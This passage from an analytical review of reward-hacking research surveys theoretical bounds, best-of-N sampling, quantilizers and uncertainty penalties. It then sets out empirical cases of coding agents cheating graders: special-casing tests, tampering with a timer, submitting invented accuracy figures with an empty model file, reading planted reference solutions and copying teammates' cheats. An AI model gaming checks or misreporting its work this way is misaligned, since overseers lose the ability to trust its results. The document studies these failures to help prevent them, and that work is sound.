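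Wang and Huang's proof also assumes that the dimensions are separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, the case for rewarding basic skills is stronger. Wang and Huang accept that links like this would reduce the distortion. They argue that some would remain as long as the links were imperfect, but they don't prove it.

Only their second theorem, which is about tools, requires the fifth axiom. As an agent gets more tools, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of tools, and each pair that interacts adds a new way for the work to go wrong. Suppose every pair interacts, and the overseers can evaluate five dimensions for each tool. With 10 tools there are 55 dimensions, and the overseers cover 50 of them, or 91%. With 100 tools they cover 500 out of 5,050, or about 10%, and with 1,000 tools about 1%. Coverage tends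 to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

One objection is that overseers don't have to check each pair separately. If an agent uses several tools to prepare an invoice, checking the final amount can reveal a mistake in any of them. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complicated the evaluator is. This reply is unconvincing because the overseers' own objective in Wang and Huang's model is also a single number, and an agent that received that number as its score would have no reason to neglect anything that mattered.

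Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without bound as agents gain tools, but the theorem about coverage doesn't establish this. If the score covered nothing, all the agent's weights would be (1 − λ)w_i. These are in the right proportions, so the agent would divide its effort perfectly.

The effect of lower coverage depends on how strongly the score rewards the dimensions it still covers. The table extends the square-root example to many equally important dimensions, with λ = 0.5. In the middle column, r stays at 1 for each scored dimension. In the last column, the developers divide a fixed total reward among the scored dimensions, so r rises as coverage falls.

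| Share of dimensions scored | Loss of quality, same reward per scored dimension | Loss of quality, fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

A drop in coverage can make the loss much larger or much smaller. Adding tools is most dangerous if developers keep the total reward the same but apply it to a shrinking part of what matters.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains by making its work harder to evaluate, and that overseers might then be worse off with a more capable agent. To prove the first conjecture, they would need to show that the net benefit of this manipulation keeps rising with capability, which they haven't done in general.

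### How much information a safe objective needs

These results hold whether or not the outcome is disastrous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine when the outcome would be disastrous. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score an outcome regardless of how the agent brought it about. Their agent understands its environment and chooses a policy that maximises the proxy reward.

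Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so the software still passes. The utility could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

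Catastrophe here means that the average true reward is below some threshold V, which lies between two baselines. The first is an agent whose policy contains no information about the world or about human preferences. It will probably do nothing useful, but it won't do much harm either. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and stay there. The second is a highly capable agent with an objective unrelated to human preferences, which is much more dangerous because it may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

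Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

(1/p) × d(V, v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the average true reward from pursuing the best unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two biased coins are, if one lands heads with probability V and the other with probability v. To find p, take each outcome, ask how likely a capable agent would be to achieve it if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and choose the highest answer. The factor 1/p appears because the agent can't achieve most outcomes, so the designer needs to specify many alternatives.

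If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, d is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot for people to write down, but far less than the 10^15 bits that Nayebi's critic estimated for a pretraining set.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much higher. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. But identifying a safe outcome takes far less information than describing it fully, unless almost every detail affects whether it is safe. For d to reach one terabyte with V at 0.5, v would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion).

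The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns a blackout on Monday is bad learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by putting outcomes into groups. The agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group.

Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, but they show this only for a special case where each environment makes either all or none of a group's outcomes achievable. If one group were "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent could probably reach some outcome in it almost every time. Then p would be close to 1, and with the same V and v as before, the lower bound would fall to about 4 bits. The information a safe objective needs therefore depends heavily on how well the agent can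 generalise.

### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit, optimised by some amount, gives a better result than the harmless baseline. The only further condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. A penalty for moving away from those policies limits the optimisation, much like the penalty in RLHF.

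This works because a small amount of optimisation makes policies with a high proxy reward slightly more common. If those policies also tend to have a high true reward, the average true reward rises, even if the proxy is badly wrong about a few rare policies.

This can happen with the medical assistant. Suppose it initially produces a right answer, a referral and a wrong answer equally often, for an average true reward of about 1.67. A fourth outcome, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −100, initially occurs once in a million replies. Under the penalty, optimisation of strength s multiplies the relative probability of each outcome by e^(s × proxy reward). At strength 1, the fourth outcome has a probability of 0.3%, and the average true reward rises to about 2.5. At strength 2, its probability is 78%, and the average falls to about −77.

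Goldilocks' Law doesn't tell developers how strong the optimisation should be, or how much they would gain. It also doesn't guarantee that their own proxy is one of those that help. (The next section looks at a practical method of controlling the amount of optimisation.)

Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that a designer who kept correcting the objective could specify less in advance. They also note that developers often stop training early and then keep a model's weights fixed, so a deployed model doesn't explicitly maximise its training reward. They leave open whether it might behave as if it did.

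### What "inevitable" means in each result

These results make different things inevitable, and each has its own way out.

| Result | What is inevitable | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's sampling bound | For some tasks, any affordable sample misses a rare state | A task without such states, or another source of information |
| Skalse and colleagues | Some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward | A proxy with exactly the right order, or a restricted set of policies |
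| Wang and Huang | The agent neglects qualities that the score leaves out | Scoring those qualities, or not rewarding the others |
| Marklund and colleagues | A highly capable agent causes a catastrophe | A much more informative objective, or weaker optimisation |

The results also differ on whether collecting more data helps. In Nayebi's model, a larger sample is less likely to miss a given state. For Skalse and colleagues' hackable pairs, better data can reduce the possible loss, but the pair stays hackable until the proxy orders every policy correctly. More ratings of the same qualities don't help Wang and Huang's agent, because its problem comes from qualities the raters don't score. Marklund and colleagues' agent benefits from more information but may need an impractical amount.

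Only the results of Wang and Huang and those of Marklund and colleagues include an agent that optimises the wrong reward, so only they address whether the policy reaches a bad outcome. Marklund and colleagues' result is the only one that requires that outcome to be very harmful, and it needs the strongest assumptions about both the agent and its objective.

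## How best-of-N sampling finds the errors that data missed

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to raise an assistant's scores, because it requires no further training. The assistant writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Developers also use it to select replies for later training. Like training, it searches for high scores, so it can make a rare error in the reward model common among the selected replies.

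Suppose the kidney patient asks about the two medicines, and one in 10,000 of the assistant's replies approves the combination by citing a hospital guideline that doesn't exist. The reward model scores this reply above all others. Even if raters had judged 1,000 replies to this very prompt, there would be a 90% chance that none of them saw it. But best-of-N returns the reply whenever it is among the N draws, which happens with probability

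1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N/10,000).

| Draws (N) | Chance that the user gets the bad reply | Expected quality of the best draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 4.4 |

The last column shows the quality a perfect reward model would achieve, in standard deviations above the average reply, if quality followed a bell curve. Under that assumption, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) on the best possible result, which grows very slowly. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 adds only 1.3 standard deviations but makes the bad reply over 60 times as likely.

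Drawing more samples doesn't always lower the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

### Average error and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much best-of-N can lose when the reward model is accurate on average. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between score and true reward over the replies that the original assistant, or *base policy*, writes to a prompt. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model gives the invented guideline a 1 when it deserves a 0 but scores everything else correctly. Then ε² is 1/10,000 and ε is 0.01, so the reward model looks excellent.

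It also matters how well the base policy covers the replies we want. For some better target policy, let w be the target policy's probability of writing a given reply divided by the base policy's. The *coverage coefficient* C is the average of w over the target policy's replies, and a low C means good coverage. If 1% of the base policy's replies are good, and the target policy writes only those, in the same proportions, then C is 100.

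The same coefficient limits how much a change of policy can magnify errors. A new policy's average error is the base policy's average of w times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √C × ε, where C is now the new policy's coefficient. Best-of-N can make a reply at most N times as likely, because it has to draw the reply before it can choose it. Its coefficient is therefore at most N, and its average error is at most √N × ε. If ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for 100 draws. For 10,000 draws the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because 1 is the largest possible error on a scale from 0 to 1.

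The invented guideline causes a loss of only about 0.01 at N = 100, well below the limit. But the same ε could come from a reward model that overrates one reply in 100 by 0.1, just enough to rank it first. Best-of-100 would then pick an overrated reply 63% of the time and lose about 0.06. With few draws, common small errors cause more loss than rare large ones, but this reverses as N grows.

More draws also improve the chance of finding a good reply. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N falls short of the target policy by at most

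C/N + √N × ε.

With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at about 460 draws, where each is about 0.22. Beyond that, the growing error outweighs the benefit of choosing from more replies. The best N depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and are rarely known to developers.

Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds. For any number of draws N, there is a problem on which best-of-N loses at least on the order of √N × ε. For each N, there is also a problem with good coverage on which it loses on the order of ε^(2/3). A better method would lose only on the order of ε, so if ε is 0.001, best-of-N could lose about ten times as much as necessary.

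For any method and any C of at least 16, some combination of rewards makes the method lose at least a quarter of √C × ε, however much computing power it uses. The only ways to lower this bound are to use a more accurate reward model or a base policy that writes good replies more often.

If developers choose N well, best-of-N does nearly as well as possible when no reply is much more than C times as likely under the target policy as under the base policy. This condition holds for questions whose answers are either right or wrong, because the ideal policy can raise the probability of every right answer by the same factor.

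### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of draws from the strength of the optimisation. It draws N replies and gives each a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ. The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the replies, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

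On a scale from 0 to 1, no weight can be much above 1/β. With β = 0.01, the invented guideline can become at most about 100 times as likely. The user therefore gets it at most about 1% of the time, whether the assistant draws a thousand replies or a million.

With the right β, the method's loss is of order √C × ε, the best possible up to a constant, and this guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. In the example, the method needs roughly 1,000 draws, compared with 460 for best-of-N at its best setting. No method can guarantee a small loss without many draws, because any method limited to N draws loses at least on the order of 1/N on some problem. The right β depends on C and ε, so developers have to find it by trial and error. If β is too large, the assistant stays close to the base policy and gains little.

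The experiments used small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on maths and chemistry questions. For each question, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 replies and resampled from them. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model for Mistral-7B, with up to 8,192 draws.

| Test | Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | OASST, weak | −12% | +4% |
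| Harder maths (MATH) | OASST, weak | −20% | +10% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | ArmoRM, strong | +64% | +53% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | ArmoRM, strong | +102% | +91% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from a poor reward model but lost some of the benefit of a good one. On a school maths question that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, ArmoRM scored the best right answers above every wrong answer, so drawing more answers could only help. The comparison also favours pessimism, since they picked its best β but fixed N at 8,192. They report that pessimism and best-of-N perform similarly when N is also well chosen.

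### Two penalties for moving away

Both InferenceTimePessimism and ordinary RLHF keep the new policy near replies that the base policy often writes, since raters are likely to have judged those. RLHF normally measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of ln w over the new policy's replies. InferenceTimePessimism instead approximates the best policy under a penalty on the *chi-squared divergence*, which is half of (C − 1), where C is the average of w over the same replies.

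The difference is greatest for rare replies. Suppose optimisation turns a reply into 10% of everything the assistant writes.

| Original frequency of the reply | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.75 | 5 million |

The KL penalty for a one-in-a-billion reply is only three times that for a one-in-10,000 reply, though raters are far less likely to have seen anything like the rarer reply. The chi-squared penalty is 100,000 times as large.

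The same contrast appears in the optimal policies under each penalty. For a KL penalty of strength β, the exponential factor from the Goldilocks' Law example is e^(score/β), so with β = 0.05 a reply that scores 1 gains a factor of about 485 million over one that scores 0. A chi-squared penalty of the same strength multiplies any reply's probability by at most about 21. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduced the chi-squared penalty as a training method. This method has the same guarantee as InferenceTimePessimism, whereas in some cases no strength of KL penalty achieves that guarantee.

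But a chi-squared penalty holds back excellent rare replies just as much as bad ones. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small study of the word game Wordle, gives some idea of the problem. It trained several policies and measured how much usable evidence about each one the logged games of an earlier policy contained. This measure, called the effective sample size, was 0.00 for every confirmed reward hacker checked and only 0.03 for the best honest improver, so a limit strict enough to stop the hackers would probably have stopped that policy too.

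In that study, seven attempts to produce a model that hacks its reward by ordinary reward training failed, including one with no KL penalty, so the author instead trained models to imitate a scripted cheat. This was a single run with a very small model, but it fits Skalse and colleagues' point that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

### When errors have heavy tails

So far the rewards have had a fixed maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that without one, a KL penalty can fail completely. The problem arises if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

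For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². If the policy changes so that such errors occur with probability 10/t, the average score rises by at least about 10, since t × 10/t = 10. The KL divergence is about 0.08 for t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. The policy still gains at least about 10 as the KL divergence shrinks, and the same argument works with any number in place of 10. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

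With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL penalty, even if its true reward is no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use "catastrophic" to mean only that optimisation doesn't raise the true reward. They prove that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on the training method.

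They also show that the problem can arise without a KL penalty. Suppose a system picks at random among replies that score above some threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of true quality, then as the threshold rises, the average true quality falls back to that of the base policy, because high scores come almost entirely from large errors.

A chi-squared penalty does better in the 1/t² example, where the divergence stays at about 50 however large t is. But if the chance of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the chi-squared divergence would also shrink towards zero. The guarantee from Huang and colleagues doesn't cover that case, because the average squared error would be infinite.

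If errors and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality. In 2024 they looked at the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Sampling tens of thousands of texts reveals little about the extremes, so they also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Outputting the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13.

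Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. This lowers the reward for extreme errors, but it doesn't help with the invented guideline, which scored highest on a scale that already stopped at 1.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) suggest setting the level of caution separately for each prompt. Their method uses the highest scores in the sample to estimate how heavy the tail is, and selects more cautiously when it looks heavy. I think this is sensible for errors that leave some trace in the sample. But if 1,000 draws don't include the invented guideline, their scores contain no sign of it. A heavy tail might also come from a few replies that really are excellent.

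### The quantilizer bound

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a remedy that needs no assumption about the size of the reward model's errors. A *quantilizer* ranks the base policy's possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q (say, 1%), in proportion to how often the base policy takes them.

The safety bound takes only a few steps to derive. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a. The top fraction has total probability q, so restricting the choice to it divides the probabilities there by q and sets the others to zero. The quantilizer therefore takes action a with probability at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and is never negative, the expected harm is at most

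Σ [D(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a),

which is 1/q times the base policy's expected harm. The designer doesn't need to know c. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) puts the limit at 10 times for q = 10% and 100 times for q = 1%, and adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit. The reason is that a strategy meeting the limit for every possible kind of harm can't make any single action more than 1/q times as likely, and the best use of that allowance is to spend it on the highest-scoring actions.

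Best-of-N obeys a similar bound, with N in place of 1/q. If quality is normally distributed and the reward model is perfect, best-of-100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a 1% quantilizer averages about 2.7. An approximate quantilizer can draw 10,000 replies and choose at random from the top 100. It then picks the bad reply about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-10,000. If the reward model could be trusted, best-of-10,000 would average 1.2 standard deviations higher than the quantilizer.

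A quantilizer is safe only if its base policy is safe enough. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million uses, a 1% quantilizer could cause one in every 10,000, or 100,000 in a billion uses. The risk grows when an agent quantilizes each decision in a series separately. With q = 10%, six such decisions can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but the agent then has to compare complete plans and loses much of the gain from optimising each step.

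The bound also applies to harm alone, without subtracting benefits. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizers lose their guarantee if the score can omit benefits of any size as well as costs. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden cost of 100 and half have a hidden benefit of 100. The hidden effects cancel on average, but if the costly actions score higher, a 50% quantilizer picks only those.

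Carey's 2019 experiments with quantilizers had mixed results. Carey trained agents on human demonstrations of three simple games, each with a flawed score. In one of them, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the score-maximising agents in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including video pinball, the only game where they had a theoretical guarantee. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximate true quantilizers and learn from a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

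### Rewards that account for uncertainty

Another way to be cautious is to lower the score wherever the reward model is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the score r of a reply as a range of possibilities, for instance the scores from several reward models. They replace it with

−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

As β grows, this approaches the ordinary average, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). Suppose eight of ten reward models give the invented guideline a 10 and two give it a 0. The average is 8, but with β = 1 the cautious score is only 1.6, so a reply that all ten models rate at 5 would be chosen over it.

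Hahami and colleagues recommend the bell-curve formula as the default for small groups of models, though it can be too harsh. In this example it gives −0.9, which is lower than every individual score. It can also be imprecise, because with five models the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. For heavy-tailed scores, they suggest low percentiles instead.

This works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Ten reward models trained on the same ratings may all have learnt that replies citing official guidelines are good. They would all give a high score to a reply citing an invented guideline, and the formula would hardly lower that score. Adding more models would help only if some of them had learnt from different data.

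Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents with a method that discounts rewards when value estimates or human raters disagree. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with computer-generated ratings in place of human ones. The method also assumes that the average size of the reward error stays within a bound that rises with uncertainty, which rules out errors that all the models confidently share.

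*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It adjusts the reward model's uncertainty using conformal prediction, which sets error ranges from examples held back from training. It then gives uncertain rewards less influence on the policy. This reduced reward hacking on three public preference datasets. In general, though, conformal ranges are reliable on average for cases like the held-back examples, and optimisation tends to move a policy away from such cases.

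*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that training reasoning models more conservatively on a fixed set of data amplified reward hacking when the models later learned from new attempts. This contradicts developers' usual expectation that a policy which starts closer to its reference model will be safer when it begins to explore.

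## Reward hacking on coding tests, where the states were sampled

Most public evidence of reward hacking in recent AI models comes from agents that write software. A program usually scores their work, and researchers can read the logs to see whether an agent did the task or only passed the program's checks. Agents have often cheated during training, and the scoring program has rewarded them for it. If gaps in the data caused this cheating, it should appear mainly in situations that training never reached.

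### What the cheating looks like

A coding agent typically receives a task, a folder of files and tools for running commands. A *grader*, usually a set of automated tests, then scores the result. The agent can *special-case* the tests by writing code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and fails on others. It can also alter how the grader scores the result, copy a leaked answer, or invent the output of a step it skipped.

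*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to train a small model and report its accuracy. One agent read the program that checked submissions and noticed that it never loaded the model. The agent then submitted plausible accuracy figures and an empty model file, which passed every automated check. Thaman caught the cheating by recomputing the results on hidden data.

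### How often agents cheat

According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), METR, an organisation that tests the most capable models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. An earlier METR assessment, quoted in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, found cheating in only 1–2% of o3's attempts across RE-Bench and HCAST, a more general set of tasks. The difference suggests that o3 cheated far less on HCAST, although METR may also have missed some cheats the first time.

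Agents may cheat more when they can see how the grader works. On a RE-Bench task about making a program faster, o3 could read the scoring code, and in one attempt it tampered with the timer so that it could record any running time. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without the grader's code on the same 102 command-line tasks, telling them to get full marks without doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44% of attempts without the code and 82% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 23% and 83%. These figures measure how well models can cheat when told to, which may differ from how often they cheat unasked.

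Roth, Samanta and colleagues measured unprompted cheating by planting opportunities to cheat in 21 text games and having software record whenever a model took one. In their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a model playing Wordle might find a file containing the answer, and a model in a negotiation might find its opponent's private instructions. Each of twelve models played every game in five series of three. The models cheated in 17% of series on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited planted bugs in 35% of the series where they could, but edited an opponent's instructions in 4%.

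*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 coding and command-line tasks. It added a folder with the reference solution and the tests, plus a note explaining what the files were for. The table shows how often each agent opened those files under three of the paper's five sets of instructions.

| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Told not to read the folder |
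|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 16% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, since developers seldom know in advance which loophole an agent will find. It roughly halved the reward hacking rate for four of the models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 METR test in which warnings did even less, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%.

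Opening a file is an imprecise measure of reward hacking. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. But the software recorded only the planted cheats, so it may have missed others.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Four of the five models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where a test contradicts the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating. The same four cheated on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another coding benchmark. Both teams led by Roth found more cheating on harder tasks, and Thaman found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Unlike needle states, these situations come up in agents' ordinary work, and a few dozen sampled runs are enough to find the cheating.

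### How training reinforces a cheat

An agent trained with an automated grader attempts each task many times. Suppose that in one attempt, the agent rewrites a test so that the test always passes. The grader gives this attempt full marks, and the training update makes similar attempts more likely, so the grader rewards the cheat more often in the next round.

The developers have therefore sampled this state. They have the output and a score for it, but the score is wrong.

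Reward hacking on coding tests also happens in commercial training. OpenAI found that an advanced model replaced a missing software library with a dummy version, then did the same with 19 other files until the tests passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote special cases to pass tests, which Anthropic traced to reward hacking during the model's training.

Rewarding cheating doesn't always make an agent worse overall. The true reward falls only if cheating displaces honest solutions. Suppose an agent initially solves 2% of tasks honestly, cheats on 1% and fails the rest. If training raises the odds of both kinds of success by the same factor, the agent eventually solves about two-thirds of tasks honestly and cheats on about one-third, so its true reward rises even though it cheats far more often.

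Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automated checks.) Let p be the share of responses that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is p(1 − q), assuming the grader never rejects a correct one. It falls whenever

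p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

If p rises from 50% to 52% while q rises from 20% to 30%, the score improves by two points, but correct responses fall from 40% to about 36%.

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, cheats contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the more common they are, the more the update reinforces them. Second, depending on how the agent generalises, the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones can also shift the balance between cheats and correct responses. If they favour cheats, q grows faster, but if they favour correct responses enough to outweigh the first effect, q shrinks.

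A cheat can gain an advantage if the same trick works on many tasks, since honest solutions differ from task to task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies this in a small model trained on multiplication, with a grader that accepts certain wrong answers. If updates on different problems push the model in the same direction, a shared wrong answer becomes more common when its acceptance rate is higher than that of the model's answers overall (after weighting problems by their influence on one another). So a trick that works 30% of the time will tend to spread while the agent passes 20% of its tasks, and to become less common once the agent passes 50%.

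*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the proxy and true rewards separately. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and write the answer into a file, which a test checked. The models could also change the test. The proxy reward was whether the test passed, and the true reward was whether the arithmetic was right.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the others to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) that cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

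The models that stayed honest at first may have tried the cheat too rarely for training to reinforce it. In that case, the lack of sampled cheats kept them honest until more data led them to cheat. Chance also affects when cheating rises sharply, and *SimHack* (2026) notes that the timing varies even between repeated runs of the same training recipe.

### Remedies for misjudged and unsampled states

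More data from the same grader won't correct a misjudged state. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases. In one, every response the grader accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The grader gives the same scores in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. No monitor can use that record to distinguish the cases, however long it gets. Moya and colleagues also show that no correction based only on the record, including a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, can guarantee less cheating without risking fewer correct responses.

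The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about which responses are correct, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who reads the log and recognises a rewritten test. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit and use audits of some accepted responses to correct the training updates. In their language-model experiment, the grader's score initially rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall.

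A small audit can find cheats when they are common. If 1.2% of accepted solutions are cheats, as in Khalifa and colleagues' data, a random sample of 250 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But an audit of sampled outputs can't find problems in states that were never sampled.

| Remedy | State sampled but misjudged | State never sampled |
|---|---|---|
| More samples with the same grader | Doesn't correct the error, and may reinforce the cheat | Helps if the state is common enough to turn up |
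| Independent audits of sampled outputs | Can reveal the error | Nothing to audit |
| Repairing the grader | Removes the reward for the cheat | Helps if the repair also applies there |
| Staying close to the starting policy | Does little if that policy already cheats often | Limits how often the agent reaches the state |
| Deliberately constructing difficult cases | Can expose the error before training | Brings the state into the sample |

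In Thaman's benchmark, simple measures such as removing access to the grader's private files cut cheating by 88%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without reducing task success.

### Is a grader's blind spot a coverage failure?

A defender of the coverage explanation could reply that these states only look sampled. The agent produced the outputs and the grader scored them, but no person examined them. The people who wrote the grader had checked it against the outputs they thought of, which didn't include the cheat. On this view, the grader is like a reward model that generalises badly from the cases people rated, and all four steps from missing data to harm can still apply.

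There is good evidence that examining more outputs helps. Zeng and colleagues had three models try to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and found loopholes in 22% of them, which suggests that designers overlook many possible outputs. They then used one AI agent to search for loopholes and another to patch them, while checking that honest solutions still passed. On the 102 command-line tasks, this cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating without access to the grader's code from 70% to 12%.

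Repeated searching was much less effective against an attacker who could read the code, reducing Opus 5's success rate from 99% to 63%. It still worked better than collecting up to 15 attacks and patching once, which left the rate at 73% or higher. Each patch changes the grader, so attacks on the old version may not reveal the new one's weaknesses.

The coverage explanation fits special-casing particularly well, because a test suite is a finite sample of inputs and special-cased code fails on the inputs outside it. But if the code works only on the visible tests, one new input will usually expose it. A general solution that fails on one input in a million is far harder to catch.

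Missing inputs don't explain an agent that rewrites the tests, because it could also rewrite any tests added to the same file. Moving the file out of its reach would stop that cheat. Designers may also knowingly leave a loophole open because a better check costs too much, and they would learn nothing new from more examples of it.

The reply therefore supports a weak form of the coverage explanation, in which people failed to examine the outputs that mattered, but not Nayebi's sample-size argument, which concerns states too rare to appear in any sample of feasible size. When a model cheats on 96% of problems, almost any single output contains the cheat, and the overseers only need to check it with a better test of correctness.

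### Whether cheating spreads to new settings

Correcting the grader on one set of tasks may not be enough if the agent has learned a more general tendency to cheat. Agents can also learn to cheat without training, by reading one another's work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade special-casing and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

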